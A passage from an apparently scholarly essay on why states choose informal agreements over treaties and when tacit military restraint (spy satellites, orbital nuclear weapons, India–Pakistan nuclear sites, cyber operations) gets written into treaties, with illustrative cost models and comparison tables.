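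| Implementation | Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Nuclear states keep forces and plans ready for use | Low |
| Institutionalization | Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon; Simmons and Jo | No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans the weapons | Low |
| Diversity of support | Simmons and Jo | Broad among non-nuclear states and protest movements, thin among nuclear governments | Medium |

The norm against using nuclear weapons looks fairly strong on Legro's measures, mainly because it has lasted. It looks weaker on Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's measures, which exclude the eighty years without a nuclear attack and treat the lack of a treaty as a weakness. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's indicators produce no single verdict, and there is no evidence for the indicator that would be most informative.

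The submarine rules of 1936 were precise, binding and accepted by almost all naval powers, yet they failed in the first months of the Second World War. Their failure shows that a norm's institutionalization and its influence on conduct need separate scores. It does not prove that written rules are useless, just as eighty years without nuclear war does not prove that unwritten rules are enough.

If a measure of a norm's strength counts whether the norm is written into a treaty, then codifying the norm makes it stronger by definition, and a tacit norm can never score well. To find out whether a treaty helps, researchers have to measure things the treaty might change, such as conduct, reactions to violations and the reasons officials give one another.

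### Unwritten norms and secret breaches

Several of these indicators cannot be used when a norm is unwritten and violations are secret. An unwritten norm has no text to examine for specificity and no list of parties, and third parties cannot condemn violations they do not know about.

Observed compliance is also an unreliable measure when states can break a norm in secret. Suppose a state does so three times, and each breach independently has a one-in-five chance of coming to light. The chance that all three stay hidden, and that an outside observer sees a perfect record, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

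Silence is also hard to interpret. Stimmer treats it as indecision while several readings of a norm are still competing, and as tacit approval once one reading is likely to prevail, because by then a government that disagrees has good reason to speak up. Her rule fits public disputes, but a victim of a secret act may have other reasons to say nothing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have increased pressure at home to widen the war. An observer relying on public statements would have recorded neither the Soviet role nor any objection to it.

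Researchers can look for evidence that a norm is robust by listing occasions when a state held back from breaking it although it had the means, a motive and little fear of retaliation, as Price and Tannenwald did for chemical weapons. The list can only include opportunities that outsiders know about, and it depends on a guess about what the government wanted.

A government's internal procedures are also evidence of how robust a norm is. A government that requires its leader's personal approval for one kind of operation, but lets junior commanders order a similar one, evidently regards the first as more serious. Training manuals and legal reviews can show whether a restraint has become routine. Legro's work suggests looking most closely at the service or agency that would carry out the forbidden act, since a restraint is precarious if that organization's budget and prestige depend on being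 able to break it.

Leaks come closest to a direct test, because a breach that becomes public can prompt the excuses and reproaches that scholars use to detect a norm. A bare denial is less informative, since the government accused of the breach might fear retaliation more than disapproval. The most telling reaction would be condemnation by a state that suffered no harm and has good relations with the violator.

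## Why states choose informal agreements over treaties

Governments leave much of their cooperation out of treaties, even though a state that relies on an unwritten norm has little to cite when a rival breaks it. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. They range from simple oral deals to detailed executive agreements, which an American president can conclude without a treaty vote in the Senate.

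### Avoiding a pledge, a vote and publicity

A treaty makes a promise more believable because the government openly stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. Lipson argues that governments often choose informal agreements to avoid such a visible pledge and the need for ratification at home. They can also reach an informal agreement quickly and quietly, and revise or renounce it more easily than a treaty.

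Informal agreements can deal with grave matters. Lipson's example is the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis, which included a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Kennedy was unwilling to give that assurance in public.

The history of SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, shows what governments gain and lose by keeping agreements informal. The two countries signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. As Lipson recounts, the State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union reciprocated. President Ronald Reagan kept criticising it and told a press conference in May 1982 that it "simply legitimizes an arms race". Yet later that month he confirmed the State Department's promise.

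Reagan could therefore observe the limits without a vote while still denouncing them. But he left it unclear which parts of the treaty he would observe. By 1985 he was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a new missile, and he reserved the right to respond. The Soviet government rejected such charges and made accusations of its own.

### Tacit bargaining

Rivals can also reach an understanding without discussing it, through what Schelling called tacit bargaining. In George Downs and David Rocke's definition, which Lipson quotes, a state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence another state's choices through its own behaviour rather than diplomacy. A government might stop flying bombers near a rival's border, wait to see whether the rival pulls back too, and resume the flights if it does not.

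Restraint can be stable without a bargain if holding back suits each side best whatever the other does. In tacit cooperation, Lipson writes, each side takes a chance in the expectation that the other will take an equivalent one. Forbearance is cooperation in this sense, because each side deliberately holds back from something it could do and expects its rival to hold back too. Outsiders can hardly tell forbearance from lack of interest until one side changes its conduct and the other has to decide how to respond.

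Tacit bargaining easily goes wrong because conduct is ambiguous. Downs and Rocke showed that governments with imperfect information about each other can stumble into an arms race. Lipson adds that two governments may understand the same bargain differently. American and Israeli intelligence agencies share information but also spy on each other. The two countries have signed informal accords on the subject since 1951, but these did not settle how much spying was acceptable. American officials took some of it for granted, but considered it far more serious for Israel to run a paid spy, Jonathan Pollard, inside American intelligence. Protests and penalties can gradually show each side what the other will tolerate, though some doubt always remains.

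Writing down unspoken rules may not help if the text is vague. In 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Basic Principles Agreement, an attempt to put some of the superpowers' unspoken rules in writing. It gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence and on competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement".

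### Hard law, soft law and depth

Scholars often call treaties hard law and non-binding agreements soft law, but they disagree about how to distinguish the two. Koremenos (2012) explains in *What's Left Out and Why?* that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge softness by obligation, precision and delegation together, so a vague treaty is partly soft even though it is binding.

*The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) quotes states' reasons for using soft law and hard law. Soft law lets states adapt a commitment to their own circumstances, and it suits problems they do not yet understand well enough to foresee all the consequences of a rule. Hard law can help a government bind its own legislature and agencies as well as the other state.

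Raustiala prefers to distinguish three choices rather than group them under the word "soft." Legal form is whether the agreement is binding. Depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Structure covers the arrangements for monitoring conduct and dealing with breaches. The ozone convention of 1985 was binding but shallow. The Basel Accord of 1988, by contrast, set detailed capital standards for banks, although the committee that negotiated it says its conclusions were never intended to have legal force.

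States can easily comply with a shallow treaty, so their compliance is little evidence that the treaty changed their behavior. Landlocked Austria, similarly, can observe the whaling moratorium without changing anything. Raustiala adds that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so weaker states have to change more.

Soft law can also grow out of an existing treaty. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, point out that a tribunal's decision binds only the parties to the dispute, but is also a non-binding interpretation of the rule. That interpretation affects every state subject to the rule, whether or not the state agreed to the interpretation. The UN Committee against Torture's 2008 general comment influenced the torture ban in much the same way.

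### Why states weaken their own promises

Suppose the United States and Canada agree to cut the pollution that causes acid rain in both countries. Each wants the other to comply, but international law offers few ways to enforce the agreement. Guzman therefore finds it puzzling that states in this position do not use every means of making their promises believable, such as a binding text, inspections and dispute settlement procedures. In his survey of 100 treaties, only 20 provided for dispute resolution, and 12 of those were investment treaties.

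Raustiala writes that it would be odd for sophisticated business partners to negotiate a complex contract and then deliberately make it unenforceable. Some traders come close, and he mentions the diamond industry, which has rejected state law. But diamond dealers replaced it with their own rules and sanctions, while states that make unenforceable agreements often have no substitute for legal enforcement.

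Guzman agrees with Lipson that governments may choose informality to avoid ratification, but rejects Lipson's argument about flexibility. A government would like to be free to break its own promise but does not want the other side to have the same freedom. If both want a way out, they can write an exit clause into a treaty. This reasoning answers Lipson's point about renouncing an agreement better than his point about revising one. Guzman concedes that informal agreements may be easier to renegotiate, since a revised treaty may need domestic ratification again.

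His own explanation starts from what happens after a breach. A party that breaches a private contract normally pays damages to the other, so one gains what the other loses. States almost never pay each other damages. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, and other states will offer less in return for its future promises, but the victim gains almost nothing from this. A treaty therefore makes a breach less likely, but a breach that happens anyway does more harm to the two states combined.

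The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Guzman's. Suppose an informal agreement has a 20 percent chance of being violated, and a treaty would reduce this to 12 percent. A state that violated the treaty would also lose an extra 5 in reputation. Suppose the victim of a violation loses 10 and the violator gains 4, for a joint loss of 6. The table compares this case with one in which the joint loss is 16.

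| Cost of a violation to the pair | Gain from fewer violations | Expected loss of reputation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.08 × 6 = 0.48 | 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 | Informal agreement |
| 16 | 0.08 × 16 = 1.28 | 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 | Treaty |

In general, let *p* be the chance of violation under an informal agreement and *q* the chance under a treaty. Let *C* be the cost of a violation to the pair and *L* the extra loss to the violator. The treaty is better for the pair if

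*(p − q) × C > q × L*

With these numbers, the two forms are equally good when the pair loses 7.5 from a violation. If the violator paid the 5 to the victim as damages, the pair would lose nothing from the penalty, and the treaty would be the better choice in both rows.

In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway writes that a treaty may deter violations because violators risk damage to their reputation, retaliation by the other party and enforcement in domestic courts. She adds that a state may choose a binding text to signal its commitment.

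The result depends heavily on how much the treaty improves compliance. In Guzman's example, two states each gain 5 if they comply and nothing if they do not. With a clause on settling disputes, each loses 2 after a breach. Without the clause, they comply half the time and expect 2.5 each. If the clause raises compliance to 60 percent, they expect only 2.2 each, but if it raises compliance to 70 percent, they expect 2.9.

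The same reasoning can lead states to choose weaker terms. Guzman imagines terms worth 100 to two states, with a 50 percent chance of a breach that would lose them 30 in reputation. The expected value is 85. Weaker terms worth 95, with a 10 percent chance of breach, have an expected value of 92, so the states choose those.

The illustrative table supports using treaties for the most dangerous matters only if the other numbers stay the same. When more is at stake, a state may also gain more by cheating, and a treaty may hardly deter it. Even if a violation would lower the pair's combined payoff by 16, a treaty that reduced the chance of violation only from 20 to 18 percent would prevent an expected loss of 0.32 and add a loss of 0.90. Guzman predicts that states will use formal safeguards more often when little depends on compliance.

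Guzman's model also needs adjusting for rivals, because a rival may welcome the damage to a violator's reputation. If the violator lost 5 and the victim gained 3 from that loss, the pair would lose only 2. The expected loss in the table would fall to 0.24, and the treaty would be the better choice in both rows. This implies that rivals should be more willing than friends to put their promises in treaties, which fits the long series of US–Soviet arms control treaties. However, Guzman assumes that states look for the agreement with the highest joint value, and rivals that measure their gains against each other may not.

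Guzman notes one penalty that does compensate the victim, at least roughly. If one state stops complying, the other can stop too, which relieves it of the burden of compliance and deprives the violator of the benefit. Mutual restraint has this remedy built in, since a state that has stopped testing weapons can start again. This helps explain why rivals can sometimes manage without a legal text. The remedy fails if the first breach gives the violator a lead that the victim cannot make up.

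### Punishment left out of treaties

States can also keep part of a binding agreement informal. Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty series and found that 77, or a third, provided for punishing violators. The share was 46 percent for economic agreements, 44 percent for human rights, 17 percent for security and 9 percent for the environment. About half of the agreements in these fields have provisions for resolving disputes, according to her book *The Continent of International Law*. Guzman's survey found only 20 percent, so the figure evidently depends on which treaties scholars sample and what they count.

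A treaty may lack a punishment clause because it doesn't need one or because another provision serves the same purpose. Koremenos thinks neither explanation fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since its members may be strongly tempted to cheat and it has no substitute for punishment. She argues that states sometimes deliberately omit such a clause, understanding that violators may still face punishment. By contrast, the International Coffee Agreements, which began in the early 1960s, set out penalties in great detail.

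To find other cases, she built a statistical model that predicts which agreements should have a punishment clause. Its inputs include how strongly states are tempted to cheat, whether domestic politics might make a government go back on its word, and whether the agreement has more than two parties. The model classified about 85 percent of the agreements correctly. Fourteen agreements had no punishment clause although the model gave them at least an even chance of having one.

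Half of the fourteen concern human rights, where citizens and campaigners can use a treaty to press their own government. Another of them is the convention against the financing of terrorism. It never mentions the UN Security Council, but the Council later passed a resolution that in effect enforces it. The published version of *What's left out and why?* reports that such agreements tend to join states with different political systems and unequal military power. Koremenos suggests that a government in such a group may prefer to keep its discretion so that it can go easier on a like-minded violator.

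Fourteen agreements is a small sample, and a missing clause does not prove that the parties had an understanding. They may have failed to agree on penalties, or the model may be wrong about what they needed. The terrorism convention is better evidence, because states did enforce it by means that its text does not provide for.

### The growth of informality, and who benefits

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes how executive agreements have been replacing treaties in American practice for decades, and argues that non-binding agreements now increasingly overshadow both. The growth of non-binding agreements is hard to measure because the US government did not collect them centrally or report them systematically to Congress. Bradley and colleagues say that recent legislation closes only part of this gap.

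The numbers are clearer for international organisations. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counted bodies that states founded on a non-binding agreement, such as the G20, a forum of large economies. There were 14 in 1960 (7 percent of all intergovernmental organisations), 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005 (about a third). These figures cover organisations rather than agreements, and they end in 2005. Not every field has moved steadily in one direction. Beth Simmons, whom Raustiala cites, found that international monetary rules had no legal basis under the classical gold standard, and that their legalization peaked between 1946 and 1971.

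Roger thinks states often choose informality because it suits the negotiators, whereas many scholars assume they choose it because it suits the problem. Elected politicians generally prefer treaties, which bring prestige and bind their successors, but they may settle for an informal agreement if domestic opponents could block ratification. Independent regulators prefer informality because it keeps legislators and diplomats out of their affairs. Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), a blog post on a book by Guzman, makes the compatible observation that soft law seems most common in technical fields where domestic political groups have little presence.

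When states disagree about how formal an agreement should be, Roger expects the more powerful side to prevail. After the Second World War, negotiators planned an International Trade Organization, but opposition in the United States led its government to build up the less formal General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade instead. European governments may have preferred something more formal, but they depended on the American economy and had to accept this choice.

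Roger tested his theory on 90 organisations that 25 mostly wealthy countries founded between 1950 and 2005. A one-standard-deviation increase in the role of independent officials raised the probability that an organisation was informal by about 20 percent. The same increase in domestic constraints raised it by about 13 percent. Stronger incentives to cheat lowered it by about 15 percent, as predicted by theories that focus on the problem states are trying to solve.

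Those theories also predicted that organisations with more need for secrecy would be informal more often, but they were informal less often. This is only weak evidence against Lipson's claim that governments choose informality to keep agreements quiet, because Roger measured the need for secrecy crudely. He treated every organisation that dealt with security or monetary affairs as needing it. He also took his informal organisations from a published yearbook, where a truly secret arrangement would not appear.

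His sample left out most autocracies, and he doubts the theory would work the same way for them, since their rulers face fewer domestic constraints. A democracy and an autocracy may therefore prefer different forms for the same agreement. A president may avoid a treaty because the legislature could reject it, while an autocrat may insist on one because the next president could more easily abandon an informal promise.

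## When unwritten restraint is written down

Governments sometimes write a restraint into a treaty after observing it for years without one. This needs explaining, because each government gives up some freedom to change its mind and seems to get only what it already had. Research on informal agreements, arms control and the strength of norms suggests five conditions that might make codification more likely:

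- Both sides can define the act they are giving up, as with Schelling's "no gas".
- Each side can detect a breach by the other, as it could under the 1963 test ban.
- Neither side expects to gain soon by defecting, for instance by taking a lead that its rival could not make up.
- Leaders need to bind their successors or third parties. A treaty outlasts the government that signs it, and other states can join.
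- The text costs little beyond existing practice. Raustiala would call such a treaty shallow.

These are hypotheses, and evidence can count against them. A condition is not necessary if governments sign a treaty when it is missing, and it is not sufficient by itself if it is met and no treaty follows. Governments have written treaties to protect reconnaissance satellites, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and to stop India and Pakistan attacking each other's nuclear installations, but none to restrain their own cyber operations.

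### Reconnaissance satellites

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot. The flight plainly broke the rule that states control their own airspace. At a summit in Paris later that month, Khrushchev demanded an apology. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, replied that Soviet satellites were crossing France without his permission, and Khrushchev said he objected only to overflights "with a man in it". *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) recounts that President Dwight Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. In August the American CORONA programme recovered its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government did not protest.

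The Soviet Union set the precedent for flying over other countries in space when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Four days later, the US deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, noted with satisfaction that the Soviets had established "the international characteristic of orbital space". After that, Soviet diplomats could hardly claim that sovereignty extended upwards without limit.

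In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration calling the collection of intelligence by satellite "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". Khrushchev was much more relaxed in private. That July he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields and factories, and that a country could always hide what mattered. A year later he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that he assumed each side was photographing the other. Yet in September 1963 Soviet diplomats were still asking the UN for a ban. Thomas Hughes, a State Department intelligence chief, suspected that Moscow was withholding public recognition of the satellites as a bargaining chip.

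The American government was meanwhile working to make the satellites acceptable. In July 1962 an interdepartmental group, the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy, set out a strategy in its *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy*. The committee conceded that space had no settled law and argued from analogies. Ships on the high seas may observe a foreign coast, for example, and nobody had objected to photographs from the Tiros weather satellites. The committee advised officials to say "observation" rather than "reconnaissance" and to brief selected allies orally. It also planned to create a norm by having officials spread the idea that attacking another country's spacecraft in peacetime is illegal. If the idea took hold, shooting down a satellite would damage the Soviet Union politically.

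The committee also wanted to avoid any public challenge, because Soviet leaders would feel obliged to respond to protect their prestige. American intelligence analysts had reached a similar view in a *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, which the US State Department later published. They thought Moscow would see little advantage in forcing the issue, but would campaign hard against the satellites if publicity threatened its prestige. Soviet tolerance therefore depended partly on keeping quiet about the satellites, which made it hard to put that tolerance in writing.

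The Soviet Union gave up its explicit ban in December 1963, when the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a compromise declaration of legal principles for space. *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965) describes how the Soviet bloc then tried to get the same result from the declaration's general language. It proposed that states should return lost astronauts and spacecraft only if the launch had been "in accordance with" the declaration, which it read as excluding spying. Colonel Ned Hand, a US Air Force lawyer who attended the talks, thought that accepting these words would come close to admitting that American satellites might be illegal. But opposing them put his delegation "in the posture of being against discouraging sin". Five years after the first satellite photographs, he did not regard the tolerance of observation satellites as secure. He feared that the Soviet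 bloc, the neutral countries and the many new states might together pass a resolution against them.

The restraint was finally written down because of talks on another subject, limiting strategic weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. Both planned to check compliance from outside the other's territory, largely by satellite, and they could not do that if either was free to blind the other's satellites. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the negotiators had an implied understanding by the end of 1970 that neither side would interfere. Soviet negotiators also wanted to protect their own satellites. After the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970 and French newspapers reported interference with an American satellite, NATO allies worried that the agreement might not explicitly ban interference.

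The US government did not openly admit that it operated spy satellites, so the negotiators used the euphemism "national technical means of verification". American officials also wanted to state on the record that current practices could continue. The Soviet delegation first agreed not to respond to such a statement, but warned in February 1972 that it would reply that the treaty text was enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA preferred none.

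The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* in May 1972, almost twelve years after the first CORONA satellite photographs. In Article XII, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. The word "satellite" does not appear in the article. The promise against concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so the article required very little that was new.

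The clause protected the means of verification but had no verification system of its own. A government would soon know that its satellite had failed, though not necessarily why. In November 1970 a rocket malfunction left an American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit, and leaks about it appear to have contributed to the French reports of interference. The clause also did not define interference. American officials later had to ask whether developing anti-satellite weapons would breach it, or only using them would.

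The promise lasted only as long as the treaties that contained it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. A similar pledge in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired with the treaty on 5 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite is now blinded, analysts could suspect an attack has begun. The older tolerance of satellites passing overhead never depended on these clauses and may well continue without them.

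### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Neither superpower had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit by 1962, when the United States proposed a ban as part of a plan for general disarmament. The plan called for advance notice of every launch and inspection of the rockets. The Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy could not agree whether to propose the ban on its own. Inspectors looking for bombs would also have found the cameras on American reconnaissance satellites, and advance notice of launches would have helped the Soviet Union hide things from those satellites. Kennedy sent the question back for more study. At that point verification made a treaty less attractive to the American government, because inspections would have harmed its interests more than the ban itself.

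Improved US-Soviet relations in 1963 prompted a public commitment. At the UN General Assembly that autumn, the Soviet speaker said that the test ban and the survival of the Cuban missile crisis had created a "favouring wind". Kennedy discussed weapons in orbit with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 10 October. A week later the General Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomed the two countries' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space and called on all other states to refrain from doing so.

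The tacit norm had now been declared, and the Outer Space Treaty made it law. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, a little over three years after the declaration, and entered into force that October. *Outer Space Treaty*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, traces the text to the legal principles of December 1963, to which the negotiators added new provisions. The ban on weapons in orbit was one part of a larger bargain. When President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty in May 1966, his main concern was to stop any country claiming the Moon, which both superpowers were racing to reach.

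Both governments also had reason to bind other countries. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, a year after the resolution, and other countries might one day have rockets that could reach orbit. A treaty that any state could join was more useful for this than a promise between two, though China did not join until 1983.

The treaty lets parties visit each other's stations on the Moon, but it does not provide for inspecting satellites, or rockets before launch. Each state has to rely on its own intelligence, and tracking an object in orbit is easier than establishing what is inside it. The United States had insisted on inspection five years earlier but signed anyway. The risk was probably small, since bombs in orbit offered little that missiles did not. A satellite passes over a given target only at certain times, and it would be harder to maintain and control than a missile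 in a silo.

The definition had a gap. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that put its warhead into a low orbit and brought it down before it had circled the Earth. The American government concluded in 1967 that this did not violate the treaty, because the warhead did not complete an orbit and the test missiles apparently carried no nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union kept the system in service from 1969 to 1983.

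The norm came under new strain in February 2024, when US intelligence reported a new Russian space capability that officials linked to a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied any such plan, but in April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. That December the General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming the obligation by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty gave other governments a definite rule to cite, but no way to check what a Russian satellite carried.

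### Nuclear installations in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan had not attacked each other's nuclear installations before 1985, but Pakistan had reason to worry that India might. Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor from the air in 1981, and reports circulated in the following years that India was considering a similar attack on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1985, Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, and India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, agreed orally in New Delhi that neither country would attack the other's nuclear installations.

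India and Pakistan took three years to turn Gandhi and Zia's spoken promise into a treaty. During the winter of 1986–87, a huge Indian military exercise near the border led both armies to mobilise, and fear of war may have made a written promise more attractive. But the two governments did not sign until 31 December 1988, when Gandhi was in Islamabad for a regional summit. By then Zia had died in a plane crash and Benazir Bhutto had just become prime minister. Her arrival in office and the summit explain the date better than the crisis does. The change of leader also shows why a spoken promise between two individuals is fragile, although it does not prove that either government signed for that reason.

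India's incentives may also have changed. An early strike on Kahuta offered a large gain if it could have stopped Pakistan from getting the bomb. By the late 1980s, analysts widely believed that Pakistan could build a weapon, so a strike would have achieved less. Pakistan could also have retaliated against Indian reactors, spreading fallout over Indian cities.

The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. It entered into force on 27 January 1991, and every 1 January since 1992 the two governments have told each other where their installations are. Neither has a right to inspect the other's sites. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each has questioned whether the other's list is complete. An attack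 such as an air raid on a reactor would be easy to detect, but a government might dispute whether the site it hit was a nuclear installation.

This became a real question in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts believe Pakistan may store nuclear weapons. Rumours spread that India had hit the suspected storage site. An Indian air force officer denied it and said he had not known of any nuclear installation there. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation.

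The fighting did not end the exchange of lists. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed in its *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) that diplomats had handed over both countries' lists on 1 January 2026. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), published by the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, called it the 35th consecutive exchange. The exchanges therefore also continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and the long military standoff of 2001–02. This shows that the procedure is robust, but an annual meeting between diplomats requires little of either side. Fear of fallout and retaliation would explain just as well as the agreement why neither has bombed a reactor.

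India has repeatedly proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused. The comparison is useful because both cases involved the same governments, rivalry and legal system of agreements. A raid on a power station or a factory would be about as visible as one on a reactor, so detection cannot explain the refusal. The wider promise would have limited what Pakistan could threaten against a stronger neighbour, and NTI suggests that it also fits badly with India's own nuclear doctrine, which relies on threatening unacceptable damage. The promise that became law was the one that constrained the two states less, although "economic targets" would also have been harder to define.

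### Peacetime cyber operations

States have never shown general restraint in peacetime cyber operations. They constantly break into each other's networks, mostly to spy, and the norms they have declared are meant to rule out some of what they could do once inside. In July 2015, a UN group of experts from twenty governments agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure or harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage.

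American pressure led to the promise between Obama and Xi. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions as Xi's visit approached. The promise covered only stealing secrets to help companies, and left both countries free to spy for national security. The American government said it did not steal secrets for companies, so the promise required little change from it. The United States was asking China to stop something it was widely believed to be doing.

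Neither declaration has a strong record. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms in the year after the promise, though the decline had begun earlier. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking it, which China denied. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed that states should spare critical infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia has denied responsibility.

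By October 2026 governments had a permanent place to discuss the eleven norms, but still no treaty restraining state cyber operations. Meyer (2026) writes in *Global Cyber Security* that a UN working group agreed by consensus in July 2025, after four years, to create the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject. All 193 UN members can take part. The mechanism held its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAMIB, a Russian information security association, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that the Russian delegation particularly emphasized legally binding agreements. Smaller thematic groups are due to meet in December, according to UNODA.

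A treaty on ICT security does not look close. EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* finds that the main disagreement has not changed. Some states want new binding obligations, while others think the existing framework is sufficient and want governments to carry it out. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. At its organisational session in March 2026, delegates even argued over who should appoint the chairs of the thematic groups.

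Governments adopted a UN convention against cybercrime in December 2024, but it deals with criminals and police cooperation, not with what intelligence services do to other states. Restraining state operations is harder because the same intrusion can be used to spy or to prepare for sabotage. A government that finds foreign code in its power grid may be unable to tell which its rival intended. Finding out who put it there can take months, and the accused government usually denies it. Sislin and Caddell blame the weakness of cyber norms partly on this, and partly on the lack of clear law.

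But poor detection and fuzzy definitions cannot fully explain the lack of a treaty. The experts' norm protecting computer emergency teams is fairly precise, and most governments would give up almost nothing by obeying it, yet it is not in a treaty either. Perhaps states see no point in negotiating over so small a part of the problem, or fear that one binding rule would lead to demands for others. Russia, which other governments accuse of serious violations, is also the leading advocate of a binding text, so wanting a treaty is poor evidence that a state is exercising restraint.

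### How far the cases separate the conditions

The scores below are judgements on the evidence, and several could move a step in either direction.

| Condition | Reconnaissance satellites | Weapons in orbit | Nuclear installations | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act can be defined | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Breaches can be detected | Mostly | Poorly | Yes | Poorly |
| No early gain from defecting | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
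| Need to bind successors or third parties | Some | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Text costs little beyond practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Outcome | Treaty after almost 12 years | Treaty after just over 3 years | Treaty after 3 years | No treaty after 11 years |

The periods are counted from the first CORONA photographs, resolution 1884, the spoken understanding of 1985 and the declarations of 2015. Counting the orbital weapons case from the first satellite launch instead of the resolution would lengthen its period to more than nine years, so the differences in speed mean little. Cyber restraint has not yet taken longer to become law than restraint toward reconnaissance satellites did.

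Restraint can evidently become written law without easy detection, because the superpowers banned weapons in orbit without any means of looking inside a satellite. It doesn't require a precise definition either, since the ABM Treaty left "interference" undefined. Either might still help. A government may accept weak verification only where it would gain little by cheating. If so, detection matters most when the temptation to cheat is strong, which was not the case for any of the three treaties.

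The absence of early gains and the small sacrifice required by the text both match the outcome in all four cases, so these cases cannot separate their effects. The two also overlap in principle, because a state that gains nothing from an act gives up little by promising not to do it. Pakistan's refusal to extend its agreement is ambiguous in the same way. To separate the two, researchers would need a written restraint that required a large sacrifice although neither side could profit quickly from a breach, or one that required little sacrifice although a sudden breach might be decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a large sacrifice in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, nearly 2,700 in the end. But that treaty did not codify an existing restraint, because they had been deploying those missiles.

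The need to bind successors or third parties is the hardest condition to judge. It is strong for cyber operations, which dozens of states and many private groups can carry out, but there is still no treaty, so the need is clearly not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on motives that the public record barely documents, and almost any leader who signs a treaty could be said to want to bind somebody.

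Cyber operations also differ from the other cases in two ways that the five conditions leave out. First, two governments could settle each of the other matters between themselves, even where they later invited others to join, while a cyber treaty would have to satisfy many capable states at once. Second, states in the other cases were already practicing the restraint they wrote down. India and Pakistan had bombed no reactors and the superpowers had put no bombs in orbit, whereas a cyber treaty would have to stop operations already under way. Either difference alone could explain why states have no such treaty.

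Governments also wrote the satellite clause and the orbital ban into larger treaties, one on missile defences and the other on space. Because negotiations were already under way, they could add each provision with little extra effort. If unwritten restraint is usually codified this way, the timing may depend less on the restraint itself than on whether the same governments need a treaty about something else.

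## Arguments that codification strengthens a norm

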